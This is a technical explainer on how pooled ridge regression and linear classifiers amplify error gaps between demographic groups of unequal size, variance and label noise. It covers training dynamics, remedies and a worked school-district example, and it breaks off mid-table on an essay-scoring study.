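For a very large model, the resulting errors are easy to calculate:

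- **Majority.** Estimating 100 shared weights from 360 people gives an error of 100/259, or 0.39.
- **Minority.** The same errors in the shared weights add 0.39. The true weights on the minority-only features contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the variance of outcomes, and 40 examples leave 60% of this unlearned, which adds 0.06. Fitting the noise in 40 labels adds 0.94, for a total of 1.39.

Most of the minority's error comes from noise that the model fits through the extra features, and very little comes from signal it misses. If each group had its own model, the minority's error would be about 1.2 and the majority's would still be 0.39. Pooling raises the gap from about 0.8 to 1.0, a ratio of about 1.2, and lowers neither group's error. Predicting zero for every member of the minority would give an error of 1.1, which is lower than the minority's error under either approach.

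More parameters can't supply the missing information. The 400 examples vary in only 140 directions, 100 from the shared features and 40 from the minority's examples. The minority's error should peak when the model has about 140 parameters, or ψ = 0.35, because that is just enough to fit the variation in all 140 directions. The error then declines toward 1.39 and stays there. With more features, the peak moves to larger models and eventually reaches ψ = 1, as Subramonian and colleagues found in their simulations. They also found settings in which the minority's error leveled off above the majority's as the model grew.

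Giving the minority's examples more weight would not help here, because the model already fits them exactly. Collecting a few more could increase the minority's error. With 60 people instead of 40, it would rise to about 2.6, because the model would have to fit 60 noisy labels using 100 features. The error would keep rising until the minority had about 100 people, then fall. A penalty would avoid this peak, as it does the others.

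Deleting the minority-only features would work much better. All 400 people would then help estimate the shared weights, giving errors of 0.34 for the majority and 0.44 for the minority. The deleted features carry information about the minority, but 40 examples are too few for the model to use it well. Keeping them would be better, even without a penalty, if they accounted for a variance of more than about 2.3 in the minority's outcomes instead of 0.1.

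### Spurious features and memorized examples

Subramonian and colleagues designed this case to resemble earlier work on spurious features, which correlate with the label in most of the training data but don't determine it. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers whose training data included small groups that broke the usual pattern, such as blond men in a set of celebrity photographs. They gave these groups more weight in training and measured the highest error rate of any group.

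Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst-served group. On the celebrity photographs, that group's error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks that fitted every training label. A second experiment used logistic regression on random nonlinear combinations of image features to tell waterbirds from landbirds, most of which appeared against matching backgrounds of water or land. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training label.

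Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize, which means fitting them through irrelevant features that don't help it classify other examples. Suppose a spurious feature matches the label for 90% of 3,000 examples, while a noisier but genuine feature gives the right label for 84% of every group. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize about 300 examples, while one that relies on the genuine feature has to memorize about 480. Memorizing takes larger weights, and training favors small ones, so the model relies on the spurious feature and fails on new members of the minority. If the spurious feature matched only half the labels, relying on it would mean memorizing 1,500 examples, so the model would rely on the genuine feature instead.

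Their simulations are consistent with this account. When the groups were balanced, larger models no longer harmed the worst-served group. They also prove that a linear classifier with one genuine feature, one spurious feature and many irrelevant ones can have an error of at least two thirds on the worst group, compared with less than a quarter without the irrelevant features.

In both this work and the regression example, a model fits a few minority examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new people, and reweighting those examples changes nothing. Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers do this because they learn a pattern from the majority that is wrong for the minority, whereas in the regression both groups share the same true weights, but there are too few people from whom to learn the other weights.

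Discarding most of the majority's data helped in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments because it made the spurious feature less useful. A large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. But in the regression example, discarding that data would remove most of the information about the shared weights.

The finding that larger models do worse on the worst-served group also depends on the reweighting. Without it, Sagawa and colleagues' models did poorly on that group at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) compared image and language models of many sizes trained without reweighting, and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst-served group and sometimes did better. The two results are consistent because small models trained without reweighting already did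 poorly on that group.

### What happens when a feature is removed

Deleting features helped the minority in the regression example, but it does not always help. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied regression with no label noise and more features than examples. Their spurious feature is a linear combination of the genuine ones, so it adds no information. Removing it still changes the predictions, because it changes which of the many perfect fits has the smallest weights.

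In one example, the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit it are 2 on z₁ and zero on the others. With s, the model can fit it using weights of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which have a smaller sum of squares. Substituting the formula for s, this second model has total weights of 2, 2 and −2 on z₁, z₂ and z₃.

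The second model captures the effect of z₂ correctly but gets the effect of z₃ badly wrong. For a group that varies mainly in z₂, removing s raises the squared error from zero to 4 times the variance of z₂. For a group that varies mainly in z₃, removing s lowers the error from 16 times the variance of z₃ to 4 times. Removal can therefore help one group and hurt another with the same true weights and the same model, only because their feature covariances differ. Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the general condition, which depends on each group's covariance in the directions that the training data don't cover. They also show that making the spurious feature and the outcome independent in the data does not determine whether removal helps.

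Removing a spurious feature had similarly uneven effects in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labeled examples. One network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earring feature lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. But accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, who made up 3.4% of the data, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both. In another dataset from the same study, the differences between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew and covered more directions.

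Subramonian and colleagues' theory does not cover this setup, because the spurious feature depends on several genuine ones, so the covariance and true-weight matrices do not share the same axes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies models' reliance on spurious features and proves a trade-off between that reliance and test loss. Using a spurious feature can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data. An analyst who chooses a penalty only by average error on such data may therefore keep the model reliant on a feature that fails for the minority.

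## A linear classifier trained on two Gaussian groups of unequal variance

Ridge theory predicts squared errors, but a lender or a clinic usually needs a yes-or-no decision. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues built the teacher-mixture model, which can be used to calculate the accuracy of such decisions for each group. In this model, one linear classifier learns from two groups with different feature spreads and possibly different correct rules. The ridge results carry over only in part. A widely spread group still has more influence on the shared classifier, but if both groups have the same correct rule, unequal spread leads to unequal accuracy only when positive and negative labels are not equally common.

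### Two groups and two rules

Each group's features follow a normal distribution, with variance V₁ in every direction for group 1 and V₂ for group 2. The groups' centers lie on opposite sides of the origin, close enough that the groups overlap heavily. Each group has its own flat boundary, and a person's label is +1 or −1 depending on which side their features fall. The labels contain no noise. Physicists call the true labeling rule the teacher and the model that learns it the student.

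The first two settings for the data are group 1's share of the examples and the number of examples per feature, 1/φ. The third is the similarity of the two rules, measured as the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The last two, a constant in each rule and how closely the rule follows the line between the group centers, determine how common positive labels are in each group.

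The classifier is logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and it receives no group labels. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measure bias as the ratio of the groups' accuracies, which can make large differences in error rates look small. If a model misclassifies 5% of one group and 20% of the other, the ratio is 0.84, which is above their threshold of 0.8 even though one group's error rate is four times the other's.

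### From thousands of weights to a few numbers

A person's true score and learned score are both weighted sums of the same normal features, so within a group the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. If the true weights have length 1, one can write

true score = hₛ + √Vₛ z

learned score = gₛ + √Vₛ (Rₛ z + √(Q − Rₛ²) z′),

where z and z′ are independent standard normal variables. Here hₛ and gₛ are the average true and learned scores in group s, Q is the squared length of the learned weights, and Rₛ measures how well those weights align with the group's true rule. A decision is wrong when the two scores have opposite signs. Accuracy thus depends on a handful of numbers, however many features there are.

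To find these numbers, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues let the numbers of features and examples grow with their ratio fixed, as in ridge theory. They then use the replica method from statistical physics, which replaces an average over all possible datasets with a calculation about several copies of the model trained on the same data. The method then lets the number of copies shrink to zero, a step that has no general justification. This gives a short system of equations that a computer can solve by repeated substitution.

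Mathematicians have proved the method's answers correct for several similar problems in which training has a single best solution. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expect a similar proof to work for their model but did not write one. Instead, they compared the method's predictions with simulations, and the two matched closely.

### Unequal variance with the same rule

If a group's center lies exactly on both the true and the learned boundary, hₛ and gₛ are zero in the two score formulas and the variance cancels out. The share of wrong decisions then depends only on the angle between the true and learned weights, as in the ridge example with shared weights, and equals that angle divided by 180°.

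The cancellation fails when a group's center lies to one side of the boundary. In the next table, the groups share one rule, and their centers lie on opposite sides of the boundary, equally far from it. The variance is 1 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. The learned boundary is tilted by 37°, but the classifier predicts positives at the right rate in both groups.

| Distance from center to boundary | Most common label, group 1 | Most common label, group 2 | Wrong decisions, group 1 | Wrong decisions, group 2 |
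|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 2.6% | 12.2% |

Most members of the compact group lie well away from the boundary, so tilting it changes few of their decisions, while the wide group has more members near the boundary. But the compact group's high accuracy is partly due to how common one label is. In the last row, giving everyone in group 1 the same label would be wrong for only 2.3% of them, a lower error rate than the classifier's.

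Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied the two groups' variances but kept their labeling rules identical. When the groups were the same size, the classifier was equally accurate on both if their variances were equal, and less accurate on the wider group otherwise. When the minority made up 10% of the data, the classifier could be more accurate on it than on the majority if the minority was compact. So a compact group needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy.

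The motivating case is drug testing. Researchers often left women out of trials on the grounds that hormonal changes made their data more variable, but in the model, a more variable group needs more representation. More data also reduces the tilt for both groups. If the groups share a rule that a linear classifier can represent, enough data removes the gap.

### When the rules differ

With different rules, more data cannot satisfy both groups. Suppose both centers lie on their groups' boundaries and data are unlimited. If w*₁ and w*₂ are the true weights, each of length 1, the learned weights point in the direction

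p₁√V₁ w*₁ + p₂√V₂ w*₂.

Each group's influence on the classifier is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, rather than its size times its variance as in ridge regression, because regression outcomes grow with the features while a label is never larger than 1. Least squares and logistic regression give the same direction here because the labels affect both fits only through the average of label times features.

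When two equally large groups have variances of 2 and 1, as in the ridge examples, and a rule similarity of 0.9 (an angle of about 26°), the classifier misclassifies 5.9% of group 1 and 8.4% of group 2. The narrower group does worse, as in regression, but its error is 1.4 times the other group's rather than twice. The wider group did worse when the groups shared a rule and data were limited, so knowing which group varies more is not enough to predict which one a classifier will classify more accurately.

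In Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' calculations, the accuracy ratio fell below 0.8 when the rules were dissimilar and one group was much smaller. It could also fall below 0.8 with identical rules if the groups differed in size and the labels correlated with group membership, especially when data were scarce. Equalizing group sizes made the accuracies equal in both cases, but group size and variance have to be considered together.

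In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which earlier studies had found neglected minorities, accuracy rose for one group and fell for the other as the first group's share of the training images increased, much as the theory predicts. This result supports the model's account of group size but doesn't test the effect of variance, which was varied only in the synthetic data.

### When pooling helps both groups

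Pooling gives the classifier more examples but forces a compromise between the groups' rules. When the extra examples matter more, a group does better with a pooled classifier than with its own, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call positive transfer. With a 10% minority, they found that both groups benefited at intermediate sample sizes if their rules were similar. The majority no longer benefited when data was plentiful, and overfitting could make pooling worse for the minority too when there was very little data.

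Calculation shows a similar pattern for a least-squares classifier without a penalty. The next table assumes a 10% minority, equal variances, a rule similarity of 0.9 and each group centered on its own boundary. Its amplification ratio uses misclassification rates instead of squared errors.

| Examples per feature | Separate, majority | Separate, minority | Pooled, majority | Pooled, minority | Amplification ratio |
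|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 13.0% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 5.8% | 20.6% | 5.8% | 14.1% | 0.56 |
| 3.3 | 15.6% | 36.1% | 15.0% | 19.4% | 0.22 |

With 100 or more examples per feature, both groups do better with separate classifiers, and pooling their data widens the gap between them. At 20 examples per feature, pooling helps the minority greatly and makes almost no difference to the majority. At 3.3, both groups benefit and the gap shrinks. At one example per feature, however, the pooled classifier reaches its interpolation threshold and does no better than chance.

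Here amplification occurs when data are plentiful, whereas the ridge examples had large pooled gaps when data were scarce, because unequal variance magnified the same weight error more for one group. The groups in this table have equal variances, so only the minority's shortage of examples and the compromise between the rules affect the gap.

### Reweighting and coupled classifiers

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested two remedies that use group membership. The first weights each training example according to its label and group. They tracked several definitions of fairness at once, including equal accuracy, true-positive rates and rates of positive predictions across groups. For each definition, they measured how much information a person's group carries about the relevant outcome. This quantity is zero when the definition holds exactly.

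The best weights depended on the definition of fairness. The definitions nearly agreed in only one of the plotted settings, where accuracy dropped sharply in both groups. A lender who reweights examples to equalize true-positive rates may therefore leave a large gap in accuracy between the groups.

The second remedy trains one classifier per group but penalizes the difference between their weights. The training loss is the sum of the two groups' ordinary losses, including their ridge penalties, plus

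(γ/2)‖w₁ − w₂‖².

When γ is zero, the classifiers are separate. When it is very large, they share their weights, but each keeps its own constant. The best γ is zero for unrelated rules and keeps growing as the rules get closer to identical. Analysts can choose γ by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests candidate values on held-out data.

A small example shows why the majority loses little. Suppose separate training gives one weight a value of 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority, and the majority's data determine the weight nine times as precisely. Near its minimum, each group's loss is then roughly a parabola, with a curvature of 9 for the majority and 1 for the minority. With γ = 1, the majority's weight moves only to 1.05, while the majority's data pull the minority's weight down to 1.53.

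On the synthetic data, nearly the same γ worked best for all the fairness definitions. It also gave the smallest accuracy gap without reducing the majority's accuracy. The first results were also promising on CelebA, where the groups were people with and without lipstick and the target was wavy hair.

The remedy requires knowing a person's group both during training and when making the decision. If a lender may not use different models for different groups, as many people interpret US credit law, it cannot use this remedy, though it may be able to use reweighting. The remedy also doesn't make all definitions of fairness hold exactly, because some of them conflict for any imperfect classifier when base rates differ.

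### How the favored group can change during training

Replica theory describes a classifier after training has finished. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of classifier during training. The classifier learns by stochastic gradient descent on squared loss, with a new example at every step. In the limit of many features, the paper exactly solves the equations for the whole course of training.

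The simplest case has both groups centered at the origin. Let V̄ = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ be the average variance, η the learning-rate setting and t the number of examples seen so far per feature. If training starts from zero, the average weights at time t are

(1 − e^(−ηV̄t)) × final weights.

The squared loss on group s is 1 − 2Rₛ√(2Vₛ/π) + VₛQ. If the groups' rules are similar, this loss at first falls at a rate roughly proportional to the group's standard deviation, because larger features change the score more. At this stage, a group's size has little effect on which loss falls faster.

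The best length for the weight vector also differs between groups. Labels are always +1 or −1, so a group with large features needs small weights to produce scores of about the right size. As the weights grow, the vector becomes too long for the wide group while it is still too short for the compact one.

In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the majority group (80% of people) has a variance of 0.1, the minority has a variance of 1, and the rule similarity is 0.9. The table gives the squared losses for a very small learning rate.

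| Length of weights, relative to final length | Loss, majority | Loss, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 61% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 93% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The minority group has the lower loss for most of training but ends with the higher loss. With a small learning rate, the group with the larger product of share of the data and standard deviation ends with the lower loss. Here that product is 0.25 for the majority and 0.20 for the minority.

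In this example, training changes only the length of the weights, not their direction, so no one's decision changes. The classifier misclassifies 6.3% of the majority and 8.0% of the minority from the first step to the last. Jain and colleagues describe bias as unequal accuracy, but their theory compares squared losses, and in this setting a switch in which group has the higher loss does not change either group's accuracy.

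### An earlier phase when the group centers differ

The group with higher accuracy can switch during training if the direction of the weights changes, as happens when the groups have different centers. The features then vary most along the line between the centers, so gradient descent learns that direction first. Its effect appears after about 1/(η(v + V̄)) examples per feature, compared with about 1/(ηV̄) for the other directions, where v is the squared distance from the origin to each center, suitably scaled.

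In one example, group 1 has 75% of the people, a variance of 0.1 and 67% positive labels. Group 2 has a variance of 0.5 and 56% positive labels. With v = 100 and η = 0.03, the classifier learns the line between the centers after about a third of an example per feature, and the rest after about 167. Training then goes through three phases:

- The classifier first separates people mainly by group. Positive labels are more common in both groups, but it can satisfy only one of them this way, so it predicts positives for group 1 and negatives for group 2. Decisions made purely on this basis would be right for 67% of group 1 and 44% of group 2.
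- As the classifier learns the true rules, group 2's loss falls faster because its features vary more, and it drops below group 1's.
- Group 1 regains the lower loss at the end, because its larger share outweighs its smaller standard deviation.

The early phase also occurs when the groups have the same rule, variance and size. In an example where the line joining the centers gives the right label for 90% of people, the weights first align almost perfectly with that line and only later turn toward the true rule.

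### Experiments on images

Jain and colleagues tested these predictions on models and data that break the theory's assumptions. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to detect whether handwritten digits were rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other, and scaled the pixel values to control variance. When a 10% minority had five times the standard deviation of the majority, the networks did better on the minority than on the majority early in training and worse later. When rotation was also more common in one group than in the other, the group with better results changed one more time.

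In the CIFAR-10 experiment, classes were grouped by brightness, which stands in for variance. When the darker group made up 80% of the data, the brighter group led at first, but the darker one later overtook it. Changing the group shares hardly affected the results until late in training, as the theory predicts.

The CelebA experiment is the most relevant to linear classifiers because it trained only one new layer, with a logistic loss, added to a network already trained on other images. Accuracy switched between the groups for several combinations of target and group, such as predicting whether someone looked young, with groups defined by blond hair. Several other combinations had no switch, and the published plots leave them out, showing only those with a switch, each averaged over four runs. The experiment therefore shows that a switch can happen with real features, but not how often it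 does.

In synthetic tests with larger networks, two switches appeared in the error rate as well as in the loss. The pattern persisted with two to five layers, with different widths, and when training used Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent.

### Choosing when to stop

For one model, stopping training at time t acts much like a ridge penalty of λ = 1/t, and both keep the weights short. In the example with the compact majority, stopping when the weights have reached 93% of their final length closes a gap of 0.10 in squared loss and raises the average loss by only 0.002. But the same people still get wrong decisions, so a lender who stopped then to make the model fairer would not change any borrower's decision. The choice would matter if the lender used the score itself, for example to set interest rates.

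When the group centers differ, stopping training early can worsen decisions. A classifier stopped in the first phase relies mostly on group differences, even if it would later have learned a rule that suits both groups.

A penalty can also change which group has the advantage at the end of training. With a weight decay of 0.1, Jain and colleagues' network finished with the wide group ahead instead of the compact one. A high learning rate favors the compact group. For a single centered group with variance V, a learning rate of η multiplies the final squared loss by 1/(1 − ηV/2). With η = 0.1, this adds about 5% to the loss when the variance is 1 and 0.5% when it is 0.1.

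These results show that the general advice that minorities need longer training does not always apply. Bachoc and colleagues proved their version of it for minorities that are both small and low in variance, whose loss therefore curves much less sharply than the majority's. For centered groups and squared loss, the curvature is proportional to a group's share times its variance. In the example with the wide minority, this product is 0.20 for the minority and 0.08 for the majority, so their condition does not hold and the minority's loss falls first.

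The changing order also affects methods that use early errors to find neglected groups and give them more weight, because these methods may pick a group that would have done well by the end of training. Measuring each group's wrong decisions at several points in training shows whether the order is still changing, which a single measurement of average loss can't do.

### How the assumptions differ from ridge theory

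The classification results and Subramonian and colleagues' ridge theory cover different kinds of data, so neither contains the other as a special case.

| | Ridge theory | Teacher-mixture model | Training dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A number | A yes-or-no label | A yes-or-no label |
| Feature covariances | General, with shared axes | Equal variance in every direction | Equal variance in every direction |
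| Group centers | The same | Usually different | The same or different |
| Label noise | Can differ between groups | None | None |
| Training data | A fixed sample | A fixed sample | A new example at every step |
| Model size | Can vary separately from the features | One weight per feature | One weight per feature |
| Measure of error | Squared error | Accuracy | Mainly squared loss |

Subramonian and colleagues name model size as the main difference between their work and the other two. They also note that in all three, a pooled model can treat equally large groups unequally, and unequal treatment can occur even when the groups share their true weights.

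Although the labels contain no errors, least squares treats part of their variation as noise. A linear score can't reproduce a label that jumps from −1 to +1, and for a single centered group the best linear score leaves a squared error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. This error doesn't depend on the group's variance, so this setup can't represent a group whose labels are less reliable than the other's. It also can't represent groups whose features correlate differently, which was enough to cause a gap in the two-feature ridge example.

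## Predicting and reducing amplification on a real dataset

Nobody appears to have published a test of the ridge theory on real tabular data, such as loan or school records. Subramonian and colleagues compared its predictions with results on simulated data and colored digits, and Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob used images with artificial labels. Related theory continues to appear, such as *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026), which derives the limiting error in the weights of a pooled ridge model. An analyst with a real dataset should measure the gaps directly and use the theory mainly to find out what causes them.

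### Measuring the gaps

For the measurement, the analyst trains a pooled model and a separate model for each group, and tests them all by cross-validation. This means dividing each group into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test set. Each model needs its own penalty, because a penalty that suits the pooled model may be too weak for a small group's model. The analyst should choose each penalty using only the training parts, because choosing it on the test data makes the errors look too small.

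The most useful results are each group's error under both kinds of training and the signed gap (group 2's error minus group 1's). The amplification ratio can supplement these results but not replace them. If the model makes yes-or-no decisions, the analyst also needs each group's false-positive and false-negative rates.

To estimate a 95% interval, the analyst can resample people with replacement within each group, repeat the whole procedure several hundred times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. All copies of a person have to stay in the same part of the data split, or the model would train and test on the same people. If the interval for the separate-model gap includes zero, the change in the signed gap is a better summary than the ratio.

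### A prediction from invented estimates

Suppose a school district predicts final-exam scores from 30 uncorrelated features, such as earlier marks, using least squares without a penalty. It has these estimates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 400 | 200 |
| Variance of each feature | 1 | 2 |
| Label-noise variance | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The district estimates the noise in each group from that group's separate model. It adds up the squared differences between actual and fitted scores and divides by the number of pupils minus the number of features, which is 370 for group 1 and 170 for group 2. Dividing by the number of pupils would underestimate the noise, because each model partly fits it.

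The theory also needs the difference between the groups' true weights. The squared distance between the two fitted weight vectors is 0.81, but random error in the weights would produce some distance even if the true weights were identical. On average, group s contributes

σₛ² × 30 / [Vₛ × (nₛ − 31)],

where Vₛ is the feature variance and nₛ the number of pupils. This is 0.08 for group 1 and 0.13 for group 2. Subtracting both leaves an estimate of 0.60.

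The feature-to-sample ratio φ is 30/600, or 0.05. Each group's share of the pupils times its feature variance is 2/3, so the equations for the pooled model are

K = ⅔e₁ + ⅔e₂, e₁ = 1/(1 + 0.05/K), e₂ = 1/(1 + 0.1/K).

They give K = 1.259, e₁ = 0.962 and e₂ = 0.926. Putting these values into the error formulas gives the following predictions.

| Prediction error | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
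| Pooled, due to label noise | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| Pooled, due to different true weights | 0.153 | 0.329 | 0.176 |
| Pooled, total | 0.203 | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Separate models | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.184 |

The predicted amplification ratio is 0.225/0.184, or about 1.23. Both groups do better with separate models. Almost 80% of the pooled gap comes from the difference in true weights.

These errors leave out the noise in the test scores, which the district can't remove from its measurements. Including it raises the gaps to 0.73 and 0.68 and lowers the ratio to 1.06. Cross-validation also changes the ratio, because each model trains on only part of the data. With five parts instead of ten, each pooled model would train on 480 pupils. The predicted ratio at that size is 1.01 even without test noise, because having less data increases the error of group 2's separate model the most. The analyst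 has to calculate the predicted and measured values for the same number of training examples and the same definition of error before comparing them.

The prediction is also uncertain. The standard error of the estimated difference in weights is about 0.14, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.88. The corresponding ratios are 0.78 and 1.67, so the district can't tell whether pooling would widen or narrow the gap. Direct measurement wouldn't show which, because with 600 pupils the standard error of the pooled gap is about 0.2, while the predicted change from separate to pooled training is only 0.04. Testing both models on the same pupils cancels part of the random error but leaves a standard error above 0.1.

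The estimate of the cause is more reliable than the ratio. Even at the lower end of the interval, the difference in weights accounts for about two thirds of the pooled gap.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The example assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each group. A real covariance matrix for 30 features has 465 distinct entries, which for group 2 must be estimated from only 200 pupils. The estimates exaggerate how unevenly the features vary. If the true variance in group 2 is 2 in every direction, the estimated variances along the sample's principal axes will range from about 0.75 to 3.85. In group 1, where the true variance is 1, they will range from about 0.53 to 1.62. The smaller group therefore appears to vary more unevenly even if the true patterns are the same. Shrinking the estimated matrix toward a simpler one reduces this error.

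The formulas also require the groups' covariance matrices to share the same axes, which estimated matrices never do exactly. A practical alternative is to simulate many datasets with the estimated covariances, weights and noise, then train pooled and separate models on each. Simulation also avoids relying on formulas derived for very large datasets and can include differences in the groups' average features, but it can't correct poor estimates.

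Noise estimates include the effects of everything the features leave out. Group 2's noise variance of 1.5 could come from inconsistent marking or from an unrecorded influence on exam results, such as help at home. The formulas can treat both as noise if the missing influence is unrelated to the recorded features. If it is related to them, it also changes the weights that appear correct for each group.

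The remedies also differ, since more consistent marking can't make up for a missing feature. To separate the two sources of noise, the district could have two examiners mark the same papers independently. Half the average squared difference between their marks estimates the variance of the marking error. If this variance is 0.3 in group 2, perfect marking would remove only a fifth of that group's noise variance.

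The theory also assumes normally distributed features, whereas real data include yes-or-no answers and incomes with a few extreme values, so a handful of unusual people can strongly influence the weights. The analyst can train models on a quarter of the data and on half of it to see whether each group's error falls as the formulas predict. If it doesn't, the formulas' prediction for the full dataset deserves little trust.

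When group membership isn't recorded, Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, infer it from other features. They treat the data as a mixture of hidden groups and estimate each person's probability of belonging to each one. For continuous features, their model gives each group its own averages but assumes that all groups have the same covariance matrix. It therefore can't supply the separate covariances that the ridge theory needs or find groups that differ only in spread.

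Lin and Booth also have to choose which features to infer group membership from. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can pick the features whose inferred groups have the most similar average outcomes. An audit could then miss the groups that differ most.

Random mistakes in recorded group membership also make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and a fifth of each group's members are recorded in the other. Feature variances of 1 and 2 then appear as 1.2 and 1.8, and the gap between the groups in the pooled model's error appears 40% smaller than it is.

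### What limited data do to a shared model

A district that must use one model for everyone can still decide how much each group's error counts. Fallah and colleagues analyze this decision for linear regression when the groups have different true weights, feature covariances and noise. A planner chooses a number q between 0 and 1 and minimizes q times group 1's error plus (1 − q) times group 2's. (They write λ for q, but here λ is the ridge penalty.) With unlimited data, the best shared weights follow the earlier formula for pooled weights, with q in place of group 1's share of the data. The group whose features vary more therefore has more influence even when both errors count equally.

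Varying q from 0 to 1 usually traces out the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models that no other shared model dominates. According to Fallah and colleagues, this requires the difference in noise to be no larger than the extra error that the less noisy group would have under the other group's true weights. In the school district, the noise differs by 0.5 and using group 2's weights would add 0.6 to group 1's error, so the condition just holds. If the noise differed by more than 0.6, group 2 would have the larger error even under its own best weights.

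Equalizing errors can therefore require much worse predictions for one group. With unlimited data, the district's pooled model has total errors, including noise, of 1.15 for group 1 and 1.80 for group 2. Shared weights can bring both to 1.51, but only by raising group 1's error to match noise in group 2's scores that no model could predict.

Limited data make it harder to achieve the trade-off that the planner chose. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 in both groups, its true weight is 0 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, and the planner counts both groups' errors equally. The best shared weight is 1, which gives each group an error of 1. If the estimated weight is 1.1 instead, the error rises to 1.21 in group 1 and falls to 0.81 in group 2, although the average rises by only 0.01.

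In Fallah and colleagues' general result, a small mistake in the weights raises the weighted total in proportion to the square of the mistake, but it can change each group's error in direct proportion to the mistake. In large samples with uncorrelated, equally variable features, each group has about an even chance of doing better than it would under the ideal shared weights, though both groups can't do better at once.

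The best way to estimate the shared weights depends on how much the planner knows about the features. A district may have earlier marks for thousands of pupils but final scores for only a few hundred, so it can estimate the features' covariances much more precisely than the weights. If the covariances are known, the method that minimizes worst-case error is to fit least squares to each group separately and use the covariances to combine the two sets of weights. The expected extra error from estimating the weights then doesn't depend on how much the groups' true weights differ.

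If the covariances are unknown, weighted least squares on both groups is close to the best possible. But errors in the estimated covariances shift the compromise between the groups, which adds an error that grows with the squared difference between their true weights.

These results lead to a rule for how many people to sample from each group. When the features are uncorrelated and equally variable within a group, with standard deviations ρ₁ and ρ₂, and the covariances are known, the rule is

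n₁/n₂ = [q/(1 − q)] × (σ₁ρ₁)/(σ₂ρ₂).

More of the sample should come from the group whose error counts more, whose labels are noisier or whose features vary more. If the district counts both groups' errors equally, it should sample about 220 pupils from group 1 and 380 from group 2, instead of 400 and 200. This would reduce the part of the weighted error due to label noise by about 29%. When the covariances are unknown and the groups' true weights differ greatly, the best allocation moves toward equal numbers.

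The rule minimizes an upper bound on the weighted total, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. In one of Fallah and colleagues' simulations, each group had 30 people and 15 features, but the features' standard deviation was 1 in one group and 2.5 in the other. Estimation raised the error more for the group with the wider spread. When the spreads were equal and the groups had 50 and 30 people, the two errors rose by about the same amount. In a test with known covariances, the rule put 73% of the sample in one group, and the best share in the simulation was 71%. The paper contains no test on real data.

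### Extra training examples for English learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* uses real data to address under-representation in the automated scoring of English learners' short science answers. It doesn't test the variability theory, because it doesn't measure feature spread or label noise, or train separate models. English learners make up about 14% of the eighth-grade pupils in its data, which come from the California Science Test. Human raters gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. For a typical question, fewer than 4% of the English learners' answers received the top score.

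The paper measures amplification as the gap in predicted top-score rates minus the gap in the human scores, where each gap is the rate for other pupils minus the rate for English learners. Let FP be the share of a group's answers that wrongly receive a top score and FN the share that wrongly miss one. Then

amplification = (FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others).

Suppose FP and FN are both 3% for other pupils, while for English learners FP is 1% and FN is 2%. Amplification is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. If the model also gave undeserved top scores to another 1% of the learners' answers, amplification would be zero, although no learner who deserved a top score would have gained one.

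*BRIDGE the Gap* used five questions with about 200,000 answers each. To simulate a question with little data, it trained a small language model, BERT, on 1% of the training answers, or roughly 1,400 per question. Of these, between 5 and 26 were top-scoring answers by English learners. The remedy adds 20 artificial ones. A larger language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the scientific content of another pupil's top answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model then discards answers that don't look authentic.

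Each comparison method added 20 real answers, 20 copies of existing ones, or 20 paraphrases. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over 10 runs.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
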